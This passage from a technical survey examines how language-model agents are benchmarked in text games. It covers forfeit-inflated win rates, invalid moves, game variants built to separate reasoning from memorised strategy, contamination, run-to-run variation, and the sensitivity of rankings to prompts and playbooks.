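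Colonel Blotto has only two players, so its counts are easier to interpret. The last column below comes from subtracting forfeits from the published totals, assuming the other player won every forfeited game.

| Team (small-model division) | Games | Own forfeits | Opponents' forfeits | Win rate | Wins in clean games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 98 | 0 | 1 | 86.7% | 84 of 97 |
| STARS | 105 | 0 | 2 | 61.9% | 63 of 103 |
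| RLGaming | 243 | 0 | 3 | 48.1% | 114 of 240 |
| Corleone | 183 | 0 | 71 | 39.9% | 2 of 112 |
| Odyssean | 79 | 77 | 0 | 1.3% | 1 of 2 |

Corleone won 39.9% of its games, but only 2 of the 112 in which both players made valid moves. Its opponents forfeited 77 games, exactly the number that Odyssean forfeited, so nearly all of Corleone's wins apparently came from Odyssean's forfeits. Odyssean also caused more than half of all final-stage errors in Colonel Blotto across both divisions. Without its games, the error rate would have been about 3.5% instead of 8.5%.

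The forfeits distorted Corleone's win rate much more than its rank. TrueSkill gives little credit for beating a player with a very low rating, and Corleone finished fourth of five. The top three hardly benefited from forfeits, so their order is fairly good evidence of skill at this game. Odyssean's position shows only that it couldn't submit valid moves, because two clean games are far too few to show how well it allocates troops.

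### The warning rule and the choice of score

*MINDGAMES* proposes distrusting a leaderboard when more than about 30% of games contain errors and the median game that ends early does so before half its expected length. The ranking should then be read as measuring how well models survive other players' failures.

Secret Mafia clearly fails this test. Its error rate was 50.3%, and the games that ended early lasted fewer than 3 turns on average, compared with an expected 8 to 12. Games that short contain very little deception to score. Codenames exceeds the error threshold and is close to the other threshold, since its failed games lasted 3 to 4 turns and final-stage games averaged 6.5. Colonel Blotto passes the test.

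The rule is a reasonable first check, but it can't detect errors that the environment silently corrects. The Prisoner's Dilemma would have passed even if half the agents had produced meaningless output. The 30% threshold is also much stricter for large groups. Two players reach it when each errs in 16% of games, while six reach it at only 6% each. The organisers illustrate the rule with the same four games that motivated it, so it still needs testing on other benchmarks.

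*MINDGAMES* also reports that TrueSkill ratings and total rewards could disagree. Total reward adds 1 for each win and subtracts 1 for each loss. In Secret Mafia, agents in the small-model division tended to have positive ratings and near-zero total rewards, while those in the unrestricted division had higher rewards and lower ratings. The paper attributes part of this disagreement to wins that agents collected when opponents failed.

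Part of the disagreement may arise because new players start with a TrueSkill rating of 25, so a positive rating can still be a poor one, and because the two divisions had different opponents. A comparison within one division is more informative. RLGaming's unrestricted Mafia agent won 75% of 52 games, with a total reward of +26 and a rating of 3.2. An agent from the team CerebrAI won 66% of 50 games, with a total reward of +16 and a rating of 4.7. Which agent ranks higher depends on the measure, but each rating is uncertain by nearly 3 points, so neither order is secure.

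### Leaked reasoning

Some agents lose because their private reasoning appears in the public chat, as it could in the coin game. The environment accepts these messages as valid, so the error rates above don't include them.

The MindGames team Tungsten saw this often in its first agent, which produced its reasoning and its public message in one piece of text. In the next version, the model put its reasoning in a marked block, and the harness removed the block before posting the rest. The change required no extra training, and the team finished second in the small-model division.

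*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger safeguard in a nine-player Werewolf game. Its software checks each reply for text that looks like private reasoning or reveals a role, and removes or rejects that text. If a reply yields no valid action, a fallback keeps the game going.

Filtering out messages in which players reveal their roles makes the game run better but can hide a lack of skill. When Foaster's werewolf gave itself away by asking about Alice, it made a mistake in deception, which a deception benchmark should penalise. A harness should keep a player's notes private, but it shouldn't correct what the player chooses to say in public.

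### Error rates of newer models

The MindGames error rates come from 2025 and include many small models, so they are a poor guide to the best models of 2026. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from more than 40,000 matches of newly generated betting games among 12 models. Its harness lists the legal actions, tolerates small formatting mistakes, and plays a random legal action if it still can't parse the reply.

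The harness almost never had to step in for an invalid move. The highest rate was 0.33% of moves, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-6 Astra made no such errors in 3,809 moves, Claude Fable 5.1 none in 3,628, and Gemini 3.8 Flash none in 2,194. With a forgiving harness, invalid moves now explain almost none of these models' results.

Errors are more common when models have to work out the legal moves themselves. In Kaggle's chess games from early 2026, the Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game and GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five, and often more than ten.

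Chai and colleagues compared the two situations. In one version of their endgames, models saw the updated board and a list of legal moves at every turn. In the other, they saw the board once and had to remember how it changed. These are the results for six of the models.

| Model | Wins, board shown | Lost to invalid or missing commands, board shown | Lost to invalid or missing commands, board withheld |
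|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.2% | 25.5% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.8% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 93.8% |

Across all 12 models, the average rate of such losses rose from 2.7% to 27.6% when the board was withheld. Chai and colleagues say that these losses neither rise nor fall with a model's strength. That is true when the board is visible, mainly because of Qwen 3.7 Max. Some of Qwen's losses may be due to an error in the prompt, which told models that taking too many actions in a turn would force a move, when it actually lost them the game. With the board withheld, stronger models lost this way much less often. The four strongest lost at most 3.4% of their games this way, while the other eight lost between 13% and 94%.

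None of these tests involves conversation. Given their results, the newest models would probably format a Mafia vote correctly, but the tests don't show how often those models would give an illegal clue in Codenames or reveal a secret in a long discussion.

### Whether following the rules is part of the skill

Some researchers don't want to separate rule-following from skill. *LLM CHESS* (2025) deliberately tests reasoning and instruction-following together. This is reasonable because a company that uses an agent to negotiate gains nothing from a good offer that its software can't read, and a chess player who keeps making illegal moves doesn't understand chess very well.

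The case for counting an invalid move as a failure of skill is strongest when the broken rule is part of what makes the game difficult. The challenge in Codenames is to point a partner towards certain words without saying them, so a player that gives one of those words as its clue has failed at the task itself. But a requirement to write moves in square brackets is a convention of the harness, and a player that forgets the brackets may still have chosen an excellent move.

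*MINDGAMES* separates rule violations from replies that the environment couldn't read. In the final stage, all the recorded failures in Codenames were rule violations, while about 90% of those in Colonel Blotto and about 80% in Secret Mafia were unreadable replies. The argument that rule-following is part of the skill therefore applies to most of the Codenames errors but few of the others.

A legal move can still be a bad one. Llama 3.3 70B made no invalid moves in its 25,945 turns in *GENSTRAT* and finished last by a wide margin. A high forfeit rate can also make it impossible to tell how well a model plays. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compares a small model before and after training on a board game in which any invalid move loses. The untrained model forfeited 121 of its 160 games and had a rating of 1287, while the trained model forfeited none of its 154 and had a rating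 of 1525. Training made the model more useful, but the 238-point gap doesn't show how much its choice of moves improved, because the untrained model finished too few games for the researchers to measure the quality of its play.

### What to report

Researchers who disagree about whether to count invalid moves can still use the same results if the benchmark reports enough detail. *MINDGAMES* recommends separating clean games from games with errors, and listing each agent's forfeit rate and its opponents' forfeit rate beside the agent's rating. The organisers' frozen set of reference opponents comes with software that reports these figures automatically. Readers choosing an agent for practical work can then use the overall win rate, while those studying strategy can start with the clean games and check whether there are enough of them.

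Benchmarks also need to report results by role, because roles differ in difficulty and in the errors they allow. In Secret Mafia, for example, only the Doctor can make the mistake of trying to protect a dead player. *MINDGAMES* compares each agent's win rate in a role with its average across roles. The differences were close to zero in Codenames, but in Secret Mafia agents consistently won more often as Mafia.

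Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues divide each model's rating in Kaggle's Werewolf games into contributions from the roles it played. Playing the Seer lowered the ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which suggests that they had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role.

A designer can also measure rule-following directly by running the same agents under two policies, one that ends the game at the first invalid move and one that lists the legal moves and allows retries. The difference between the two win rates shows how much invalid moves lower each agent's win rate. Everything else in the prompt should stay the same. When Chai and colleagues withheld the board and also changed the prompt, GPT-5.5 won 9.5% of its games from positions it had solved before. When they withheld the board but kept the prompt nearly constant, it won 38.1%,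 compared with 39.7% when it could see the board.

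## Designing game variants

A model that plays a famous game well may be reasoning about it or recalling what people have written about it. Training data includes much of the online material on rules, openings and strategy for games like chess, poker and Werewolf. A variant changes a game's rules, payoffs, size, number of players or wording, which can help separate reasoning from recall because the familiar advice may no longer fit.

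The problem extends beyond famous games. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) reports finding Zork and other text adventures from the Jericho platform in C4, a large public collection of web text, and traces of TextWorld's code in The Stack, a public collection of source code. Dealing new cards or choosing a new secret word only partly helps, because the best strategy stays the same.

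Researchers altered stories to test language models before they altered games. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman took a standard story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 still answered that a person looking at the bag would believe it held chocolate. That model is long obsolete, but the method also works for games.

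### Five kinds of change

| Change | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Call the werewolves "smugglers", or translate the rules | Whether the player recognises the situation without the familiar words |
| Size | Give Colonel Blotto five battlefields instead of three | Whether its method extends beyond the usual case |
| Payoffs | Make defection cost points in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Whether it works out what each move is worth |
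| Rules | Remove the discussion from Werewolf | Which part of the game its success depends on |
| Number of players | Add a third player to the Prisoner's Dilemma | Whether it can handle alliances and several opponents |

Rewording a game should not change a good player's moves, so any change in play is a warning sign. The other changes can alter the best move, so they are most useful when the designer can calculate the new best move.

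### Changing the Prisoner's Dilemma

The original points in the table below are the payoffs from *MINDGAMES*. Suppose two players play a single round, and the prompt tells each to earn as many points as possible for itself. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does.

The first variant renames the moves "blue" and "green" and leaves out the name of the game. The second keeps the familiar names but takes 3 points from anyone who defects, and the prompt shows only the resulting payoffs.

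| Player's move | Original points, if the other cooperates / defects | New points, if the other cooperates / defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Defect | 5 / 1 | 2 / −2 |

With the new points, cooperating earns more whichever move the other player makes, so a player who reasons about the payoffs will keep defecting when the names change but cooperate when the points change. A player who instead remembers that defection is the "rational" choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma may play differently under the new names and still defect under the new points.

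A model that cooperates in every version is harder to interpret, because it may be giving weight to the other player's points or responding to the word "cooperate". If it is responding to the word, it should cooperate less when the options are renamed. The new names can also introduce a bias, so "blue" should mean "cooperate" in only half of the runs. The order of the options should vary too. Bailis and colleagues shuffle the players' names in Werewolf votes because an earlier study found that models tended to pick the first or last name on a list.

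Smaller penalties can reveal what a player expects. Let *f* be the penalty for defecting and *q* the player's estimate of the probability that the other player will cooperate. Choosing to defect instead of cooperating changes its expected score by

*q*(5 − *f* − 3) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f* − 0) = 1 + *q* − *f*.

The player should therefore defect if *f* is less than 1 + *q*. If it estimates a 60% chance that the other player will cooperate, it should switch to cooperating once the penalty passes 1.6. A designer can ask the model for its estimate, run the game with several penalties, and check whether the model switches at the penalty its estimate implies. This would measure the gap between predicting and acting that Riemer and colleagues found in Rock, Paper, Scissors.

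### Changing the stakes in poker

Kuhn poker allows a similar test. In the standard game, the second player's equilibrium strategy is to bluff with the jack a third of the time and call with the queen a third of the time. A variant could require each player to put in two chips at the start instead of one, while keeping the bet at one chip.

A player who holds the queen and faces a bet now loses 2 chips by folding and wins or loses 3 by calling. If a fraction *b* of the bets are bluffs, the two choices are equally good when 3*b* − 3(1 − *b*) = −2, which gives *b* = 1/6. This means one bluff for every five bets with the king, so the second player should now bluff with the jack a fifth of the time.

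The calling frequency comes from the bluffer's side. A bluff with the jack loses 3 chips against the king. Against the queen, it loses 3 if the opponent calls, with probability *c*, and wins 2 otherwise. Giving up with the jack loses 2, so the two are equally good when

½(−3) + ½[−3*c* + 2(1 − *c*)] = −2,

which gives *c* = 3/5. The bigger pot makes folding more expensive, so the second player should call more and bluff less. A model that had memorised the published solution would use one third for both. A model that adjusts both frequencies in the right direction has done something that copying the table can't explain, although it could still be applying a general poker rule about the size of the pot.

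### TCG-Bench

Alrashed and colleagues invented a two-player card game, TCG-Bench, instead of altering a known game. Each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. Some cards stay on the table and attack every turn, some have a single effect, and some take effect only under certain conditions. The program that runs the game is public, but the 30 cards used for the leaderboard are private. If those cards leak, the researchers can replace them without changing the program.

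The opponent is a program with adjustable strength. For each legal move, it plays *k* random continuations to the end of the game, then picks the move that won most often. The 17 models' average win rate fell from 35.8% at *k* = 1 to 13.1% at *k* = 5 and 2.5% at *k* = 1,000. The next table shows five of the models, which played 600 games at each level.

| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
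| Grok 3 Mini | 53.4% | 18.2% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 52.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 36.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.0% | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.0% | 30.4% | 16.4% |

Grok 3 Mini ranked first of these five against the weakest opponent and last against the strongest. Thinking helped Gemini at *k* = 1 and hurt it at the other two levels. The cards and rules were the same throughout, so familiarity can't explain these reversals. If a variant of a famous game reorders the models, the reason may likewise be that the variant is harder, rather than less familiar.

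A more sophisticated opponent isn't always stronger. The researchers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates its simulations on promising lines of play. Three Qwen models won about 56% to 73% of their games against it, far more than against the simpler program.

To measure the effect of contamination, the researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, a small model, on 2,000 examples of expert play mixed with 8,000 ordinary training examples. Its win rate at *k* = 5 rose from 16% to 30%, well above that of any of the much larger models in the main test. This is good evidence that a little practice can distort a ranking, but weaker evidence of memorisation, because the researchers compared the trained model with the untrained one. Training on properly formatted moves may also have reduced the number of unreadable replies, which the harness replaces with random moves. Training a second copy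 only on ordinary examples, and counting valid replies before and after training, would help separate these effects.

Private cards also give the benchmark only limited protection. Models must read the card descriptions to play, so testing a commercial model sends them to its provider. And a developer can use the public program to generate unlimited practice, and the skill might well carry over to other cards.

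The researchers say that replacing the cards keeps results comparable over time, but their own public set turned out to be harder than the private one. Qwen3-235B won about 33% of its games at *k* = 2 with the private cards and about 19% with the public ones. A lower score with new cards could therefore mean that those cards are harder, not that the old scores were inflated.

TCG-Bench also varies the wording by offering the whole game in English and Arabic. Its headline result, that Qwen3-32B does 47.4% worse in Arabic, is unreliable. One chart gives win rates of 21.5% in English and 11.2% in Arabic, while the full results table gives 17.5% for both. The gap for Qwen3-235B, 11.1% in English against 6.5% in Arabic, is better supported. Even a real gap wouldn't show that the models relied on English strategy guides, because they also made more formatting errors in Arabic.

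### Generated games

Researchers can also have a program write new games. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) introduced gg-bench, in which a language model writes the rules of a new two-player game and the code to run it. Other programs learn the game by playing against themselves, then serve as opponents for the language models being tested. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7% to 9% of their games, while reasoning models of the time, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, won 31% to 36%. *GENSTRAT*, the source of some error rates in the previous section, is a newer example that has betting games and uses models from 2026.

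A newly invented game has no published strategy guides for a model to recall. But a language model that writes games will probably borrow from games in its training data, and Alrashed and colleagues warn that generated tests can be repetitive and reflect the generator's biases. A low win rate in an unfamiliar game doesn't show that a model's success elsewhere came from recall, because the new game may be hard for everyone or its opponent may be unusually strong.

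### Controlling for difficulty

A model that does worse in a variant than in the original may not have been relying on recall. Suppose a model wins 70% of its games in the original and 55% in the variant, against the same opponent program. A simple search program, which starts from the rules and has no memory of either version, drops from 60% to 45%. On the Elo scale, the model falls by 112 points and the search program by 105, which leaves only 7 points that familiarity with the original could explain.

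The random-rollout program from TCG-Bench could serve as this kind of reference player in many games. A designer could also adjust the opponent until the reference player wins equally often in both versions. Where a solver can find an equilibrium, as in small poker games, measuring how far the model's moves are from the best ones is better still.

A player that moves at random is the simplest baseline, but comparisons with it need careful reporting. Alrashed and colleagues say that the models they tested are worse than random players. Yet win rates rose when they made the harness better at recognising a model's intended move, so that it substituted fewer random ones. Qwen3-235B went from about 20% to 33% at *k* = 2. If the model's own moves were worse than random, its win rate should have fallen.

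Changing the number of players can also upset the balance between the sides. In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) show that in large groups without a detective, the two sides have comparable chances when the number of Mafia members grows with the square root of the number of players. Going from 100 players to 400 would mean doubling the Mafia. With even one detective, the Mafia has to grow in proportion to the group. These results are for large groups, so simulation is a better guide for a six-player game.

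Removing a rule can make a game nearly impossible to win. He and colleagues removed the discussion from Dead Last, in which the last three players win only if they all propose the same division of 100 points. The share of finals that ended in agreement fell from 40% to 2%. No model won more than 2% of its games, so this variant can hardly distinguish good players from bad ones.

The same change to Werewolf was more informative. The range of the models' ratings shrank from 725 points to 232, so discussion accounted for most of the difference between models. This effect is not visible in the ranking, which stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.91.

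A difference caused by chance can also look like an effect of the variant. In Survivor, He and colleagues found that replaying the original version from the same starting position changed the winner in 73% of matched games. A designer should therefore replay the original as well as the variant and check whether the variant changes results more than a replay does.

Making several variants of each kind also helps, since any one may be unusually hard or confusingly written. Human players can show whether a variant is playable and how hard it is, but they too may know the original game. It is best to compare people who know the original with people who have never played either version. If newcomers also find the variant harder than the original, lost familiarity doesn't fully explain lower scores on the variant. TCG-Bench and SocialGym lack human results.

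### One name, several games

Benchmarks often change a game without labeling it a variant. Three suites have a game called Werewolf or Mafia, but the rules differ between them in important ways.

| | Werewolf Arena | SocialGym | MindGames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Werewolves or Mafia | 2 | 2 | 2 in the published example |
| Special roles | Seer, Doctor | Seer, Witch | Doctor, Detective |
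| Who speaks | Players bid for up to 8 turns a day | The program assigns turns | The program calls on all survivors |
| Private information | Each player also keeps its own summaries of past debates | Werewolves see each other's night votes | Mafia members share a private channel |

If eliminations are random, the villagers are much less likely to win with six players than with eight. *A Mind Game*, a guide to playing Werewolf at parties, recommends at least seven players and preferably nine or eleven, so two of the three suites use fewer players than it recommends.

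The special roles also matter. The Doctor has to guess whom the werewolves will attack. The Witch, which SocialGym takes from the published game *The Werewolves of Millers Hollow*, can save the victim after learning who it is, and can also poison someone. SocialGym keeps players' roles hidden when they die, so the villagers don't find out whether they have eliminated a werewolf. To do well, a model has to cope with more uncertainty than if each death revealed a role.

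Speaking rules can change which skills a game tests. In Werewolf Arena, before each turn, every player bids from 0 to 4 to show how much it wants to speak, and the highest bidder goes next. Ties favour players whom the last speaker mentioned. In one game, after the Seer exposed a werewolf named Ginger, she and her partner Jackson both bid 4, while the others bid 0 or 2. Anyone who could see the bids would have had a strong clue that Jackson was a werewolf too. GPT-4's werewolves drew suspicion partly by speaking too often, which they could hardly have done if every player had the same number of turns.

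The Prisoner's Dilemma varies just as much. SocialGym's version has two players who can't talk, while MindGames' version has three who talk before every decision and are rewarded according to rank. Both last five rounds, but a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

SocialGym also simplifies several commercial games. In the published version of Spyfall, the Spy can interrupt the round to guess the secret location. SocialGym removes this option, so the other players risk less by naming the location aloud. Six of its ten models named it in 19% to 82% of their games. Researchers would want to restore the rule and see whether the models become more careful before treating this as a general failure to keep secrets.

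### How TextArena labels its games

TextArena identifies a game by a name and a version number, as in "TicTacToe-v0" or "Poker-v0". Some related games have separate names, such as Poker and KuhnPoker, or PrisonersDilemma and IteratedPrisonersDilemma. Other variants are settings of one game, like the nine difficulty levels of 2048 that Lou and colleagues counted separately.

The label doesn't always determine the game, however. In the scripts that Guertler and colleagues publish, the user chooses the number of players after selecting the environment. Poker accepts 2 to 15 players and Secret Mafia accepts 5 to 15, so two researchers can both report results for "Poker-v0" when one ran a two-player game and the other a six-player game. Along with the label and score, researchers should report the number of players, any changed settings and the release of the TextArena package, which has its own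 version number.

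## Making results repeatable

Two researchers who run the same release of TextArena with the same settings will still see different games, because the models won't give the same replies twice. How much this matters depends on what they want to repeat. They may want to reproduce the same games move for move, but more often they want new games to give the same ranking. They may also want to know whether their conclusion holds when somebody else writes the prompts and the code around the model. A ranking can be very stable across new games and still change completely under a different prompt.

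### Why long games diverge

Language models normally choose their words partly at random. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *MEMO* that some models' replies vary even with settings that should remove this randomness. During play, each reply becomes part of what the players read next, so a small early difference can change the rest of the game.

Suppose a game has 40 messages, and each has a 98% chance of coming out essentially the same in a rerun. The chance that the whole game goes the same way is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Real games can be much less predictable. In the Survivor replays by He and colleagues, 73% had a different winner, not far below the 83% expected if all six players were equally likely to win.

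Random seeds make only the environment's part of a game repeatable. A seed is a number that makes a program produce the same "random" choices each time, so it can fix the cards, roles and seats. *Werewolf Arena Benchmark*, a small project inspired by Bailis and colleagues' *Werewolf Arena*, fixes the seeds and always uses the same seven computer-controlled opponents. In a 40-game test, the model plays each of four roles ten times, but its results still vary from run to run.

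Recorded moves are easier to repeat. He and colleagues fed the moves from their logs back into the version of the game engine that had run each match, which let them recover every vote, bribe and trade. Anyone with the logs and the engine can check the scoring this way without calling a model.

Commercial models add a further problem because their providers can withdraw them or change which model a name refers to. He and colleagues list the exact files that anyone can download for the seven open models in SocialGym, but they give only names such as "gpt-5-mini" for the three OpenAI models.

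Opponents change too. GTO Wizard AI, the poker program that Provost and colleagues use as an opponent, runs on GTO Wizard's servers, and the company plans to keep improving it. A model that loses 16 big blinds per hundred hands to a future version may be better than one that lost the same amount to the 2026 version. On a live leaderboard, the pool of opponents changes as agents join and leave.

New games can still give the same ranking. He et al. calculated separate ratings from the earlier and later halves of their starting deals, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.88. Ratings from early and late seats had a correlation of 0.93. But these checks used models that differed widely in strength and only one set of prompts, so they don't show how well the ranking would hold with different prompts.

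### MEMO

Xie and colleagues studied run-to-run variation and the effect of prompts. Their method, MEMO, improves a model's prompt for a game without retraining the model. The model first plays 50 games with each of eight versions of the prompt, against a copy of itself that uses the ordinary prompt. MEMO keeps the versions with the highest TrueSkill ratings after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. The model then reads some of the finished games and adds lessons to a shared store of notes.

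MEMO writes new versions of the prompt using these notes or a randomly chosen style of play. Some later games start from rare positions reached in earlier ones. After five rounds, totaling 2,000 games, MEMO outputs the best prompt and notes it has found.

The researchers ran this process three times for each game and tested every result in 50 games against each of three other models. To measure the spread, they divided the standard deviation of the three runs' win rates by their mean. If the runs won 40%, 50% and 60% of their games, for example, the standard deviation would be 10 points and the spread 20%. They call this the relative standard error, although a standard error normally also accounts for the number of runs.

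The table shows GPT-4o-mini's win rates with the ordinary prompt, with an added instruction to reason step by step, and with MEMO.

| Game | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNegotiation (trading resources) | 31.3% | 27.8% | 54.9% |
| TwoDollar (splitting $2) | 32.2% | 25.7% | 52.4% |
| Kuhn poker | 39.1% | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Briscola (an Italian card game) | 0.3% | 30.4% | 42.7% |
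| SimpleTak (a board game) | 21.4% | 24.8% | 41.8% |
| Average | 25.1% | 31.1% | 49.5% |

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 20.9% to 44.3%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may depend less on their instructions. Still, the Briscola result is a reason to be cautious about any score from a single prompt. GPT-4o-mini seems unable to play the game at all with the ordinary prompt, but it won almost a third of its games when asked to reason first.

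The average spread fell from 44.9% to 6.4% for GPT-4o-mini and from 30.1% to 6.1% for Qwen. Much of this apparent gain in stability may be an effect of the measure, which divides by the win rate and so becomes very large when a player hardly ever wins. GPT-4o-mini's 0.3% win rate in Briscola amounts to one or two wins in 450 games. If all the wins came in one run, the spread for that game would be 173%.

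Xie and colleagues describe the reported spread as an average across the five games. If it was calculated that way, chance alone would produce a spread of about 40% for the ordinary prompt and about 8% for MEMO, even if the model played equally well in every run. The fall from 44.9% to 6.4% could then come almost entirely from the model winning more often with MEMO. Some of the instability is probably real, though, since the step-by-step prompt had a spread of 28.7% and chance would explain only about 12%.

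The paper also reports a sevenfold reduction, but this comes from comparing GPT-4o-mini, at 6.4%, with a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, at 43.3%. The evidence that MEMO raises win rates is much stronger than the evidence that it makes results more repeatable.

### Rewording the rules of poker

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, play Kuhn poker with five differently worded prompts. The prompts addressed the player as a gladiator, a unit in a computer system, a sage in a temple, a friend at a game night or a spy. The cards, moves and payoffs were the same with every prompt.

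The researchers compared pairs of rankings using Kendall's τ. When there are no ties, τ is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six models form 15 pairs, so if the rankings from two prompts match on 12 pairs and differ on 3, τ is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. The values of τ varied considerably between pairs of prompts, and individual models often changed rank.

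Xie and colleagues call the prompts nearly equivalent, which is true of the rules but not of the tone. In the gladiator prompt, the model is told to show "RUTHLESS tactical brilliance", while in the game-night prompt it is told there is no pressure. A model that bets more aggressively as a gladiator may just be following instructions. Each match also lasts only three hands, so luck has a large effect on the results. Running the tournament twice with the same prompt would show how much the rankings change by luck alone.

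### What carried over

Xie and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini the prompt and notes from one game while it played another. Notes from the board game SimpleTak raised its win rate in Kuhn poker by 25.9 points, to 65.0%. Notes from TwoDollar, in which players haggle over money, raised its win rate in SimpleTak by 26.4 points. But notes from Briscola lowered its SimpleTak win rate by 7.1 points.

Each of these figures comes from 50 matches, so the two large gains are convincing, but the loss could easily be due to chance. A board game probably teaches little about bluffing in Kuhn poker. The researchers suggest that the model learned general habits such as taking turns properly, formatting its moves and planning a little ahead. If so, its Kuhn poker score with the ordinary prompt partly reflected a lack of these habits.

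Notes written for one model didn't always suit another. GPT-4o-mini's notes helped Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in all three games tested, with the largest gain, 35 points, in TwoDollar. With the same notes, the stronger Grok 4 Fast gained 23.3 points in TwoDollar but lost 8.0 in Briscola and 6.0 in Kuhn poker. The researchers think the notes interfered with strategies that already worked, although both losses are small enough that they could be due to chance. A prompt tuned on one model may therefore favour that model over others.

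### Good and bad advice in SocialGym

He and colleagues tested whether a model could write itself useful advice. They gave a text of over 1,000 words to every player on one side of a game, while the other side used the same model without it. They did this for both sides of Werewolf, Spyfall and The Resistance, with 60 starting deals for each side of each game. For each side, they converted the change in win rate from *p*₀ to *p* into Elo points,

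400 × [log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − log₁₀(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀))],

and averaged the results.

These are the changes for GPT-5-mini.

| Added text | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General advice about social games | −17 | −53 to +19 |
| Playbook written from the rules, then revised twice | −157 | −208 to −106 |
| Short lessons after each lost game | +19 | −18 to +57 |
| Playbook written after ten games against itself | +51 | +16 to +90 |

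The playbook written from the rules contained some very bad advice. In The Resistance, hidden spies can secretly make the missions they join fail. The playbook told the spies to do this whenever both were on the same mission, which exposed them both. The spies' win rate fell from 33% to 2%, a loss of nearly 590 Elo points. Because the average covers six combinations of game and side, this result accounts for about 98 points of the average loss of 157.

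The same method also produced bad advice for Werewolf. It recommended probe votes, such as "I'll vote X now to see who defends them." Villagers who followed it put 48% of their votes on a werewolf, compared with 68% without it. The advice also exposed the werewolves. When they had the playbook, both werewolves proposed a probe vote on day one in 95% of games, and they drew 82% of the villagers' votes. Qwen3-32B's playbooks contained neither instruction, and its average changed by only 16 points.

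The playbook written from experience was better. Its advice for Werewolf was to settle on a consistent persona before lying and to make narrow claims, such as the result of one inspection on one night. The werewolves' win rate rose from 37% to 67%. Werewolf accounts for about 47 of the 51 points gained on average, and results in Spyfall and The Resistance barely changed. Further rounds of play and revision didn't improve on the first playbook. Qwen3-32B's gain of 22 points could be due to chance.

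### A score for the model and its harness

A few pages of bad advice lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 157 points when it played against itself. In SocialGym's main tournament, which isn't directly comparable but gives a sense of scale, 56 points separate GPT-5-mini from GPT-4o, and 200 separate the first model from the last. Together with the earlier evidence from move checkers and poker rules, this means that a score describes a model and its harness, not the model alone. Until someone tests other instructions, the claim that GPT-5-mini is a better werewolf than GPT-4o applies only to the set both models were given.

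A benchmark can give every model the same short prompt, which is simple but may suit some models better than others. It can also let each developer write a prompt, as MindGames did, but then it compares developers' work as well as models. Either choice is reasonable if it is stated on the leaderboard.

Testing several prompts need not require more games. Suppose a model's true win rate varies between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the budget allows 300 games. If all the games use one prompt, the estimate of the model's average win rate across such prompts has a standard error of √(6² + 2.9²) = 6.7 points, where 2.9 is the error due to chance in the 300 games. Playing more games with that prompt could not bring the standard error below 6 points. Using five prompts for 60 games each reduces it to √(6²/5 + 2.9²) = 3.9 points.

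### MG-Ref

The MindGames organisers released MG-Ref, a set of fixed opponents, so that developers could test new agents after the competition without a live pool of opponents. *MINDGAMES* describes how MG-Ref works.

The organisers chose final-stage agents with good ratings and fairly few errors as opponents. In2AI, STARS and RLGaming supply the opponents for Colonel Blotto, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames. RLGaming, Tungsten, Odyssean and Phoebus supply those for Secret Mafia. These agents all use models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. The models are open, so no provider can withdraw them.

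A new agent then plays a fixed schedule of 198 games.

| Game | Schedule | Games | 95% margin for the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 3 opponents × 2 seats × 5 repeats | 30 | ±18 points |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 pairs of opponents × 3 seats × 2 seating orders × 2 repeats | 36 | ±16 points |
| Codenames | 4 roles × 3 teammates × 3 repeats | 36 | ±16 points |
| Secret Mafia | 4 choices of duplicate × 6 seats × 4 repeats | 96 | ±10 points |

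Secret Mafia needs six players, but the new agent and its four opponents make only five, so one opponent appears twice in each game. The agent sits in every seat equally often. Because the game assigns roles at random, the agent should be Mafia in about 32 games and the Doctor in about 16, which is too few to tell much about how well it plays the Doctor.

Each match has its own seed. Anyone who runs the schedule again gets the same seats, roles and order of matches, but not the same replies.

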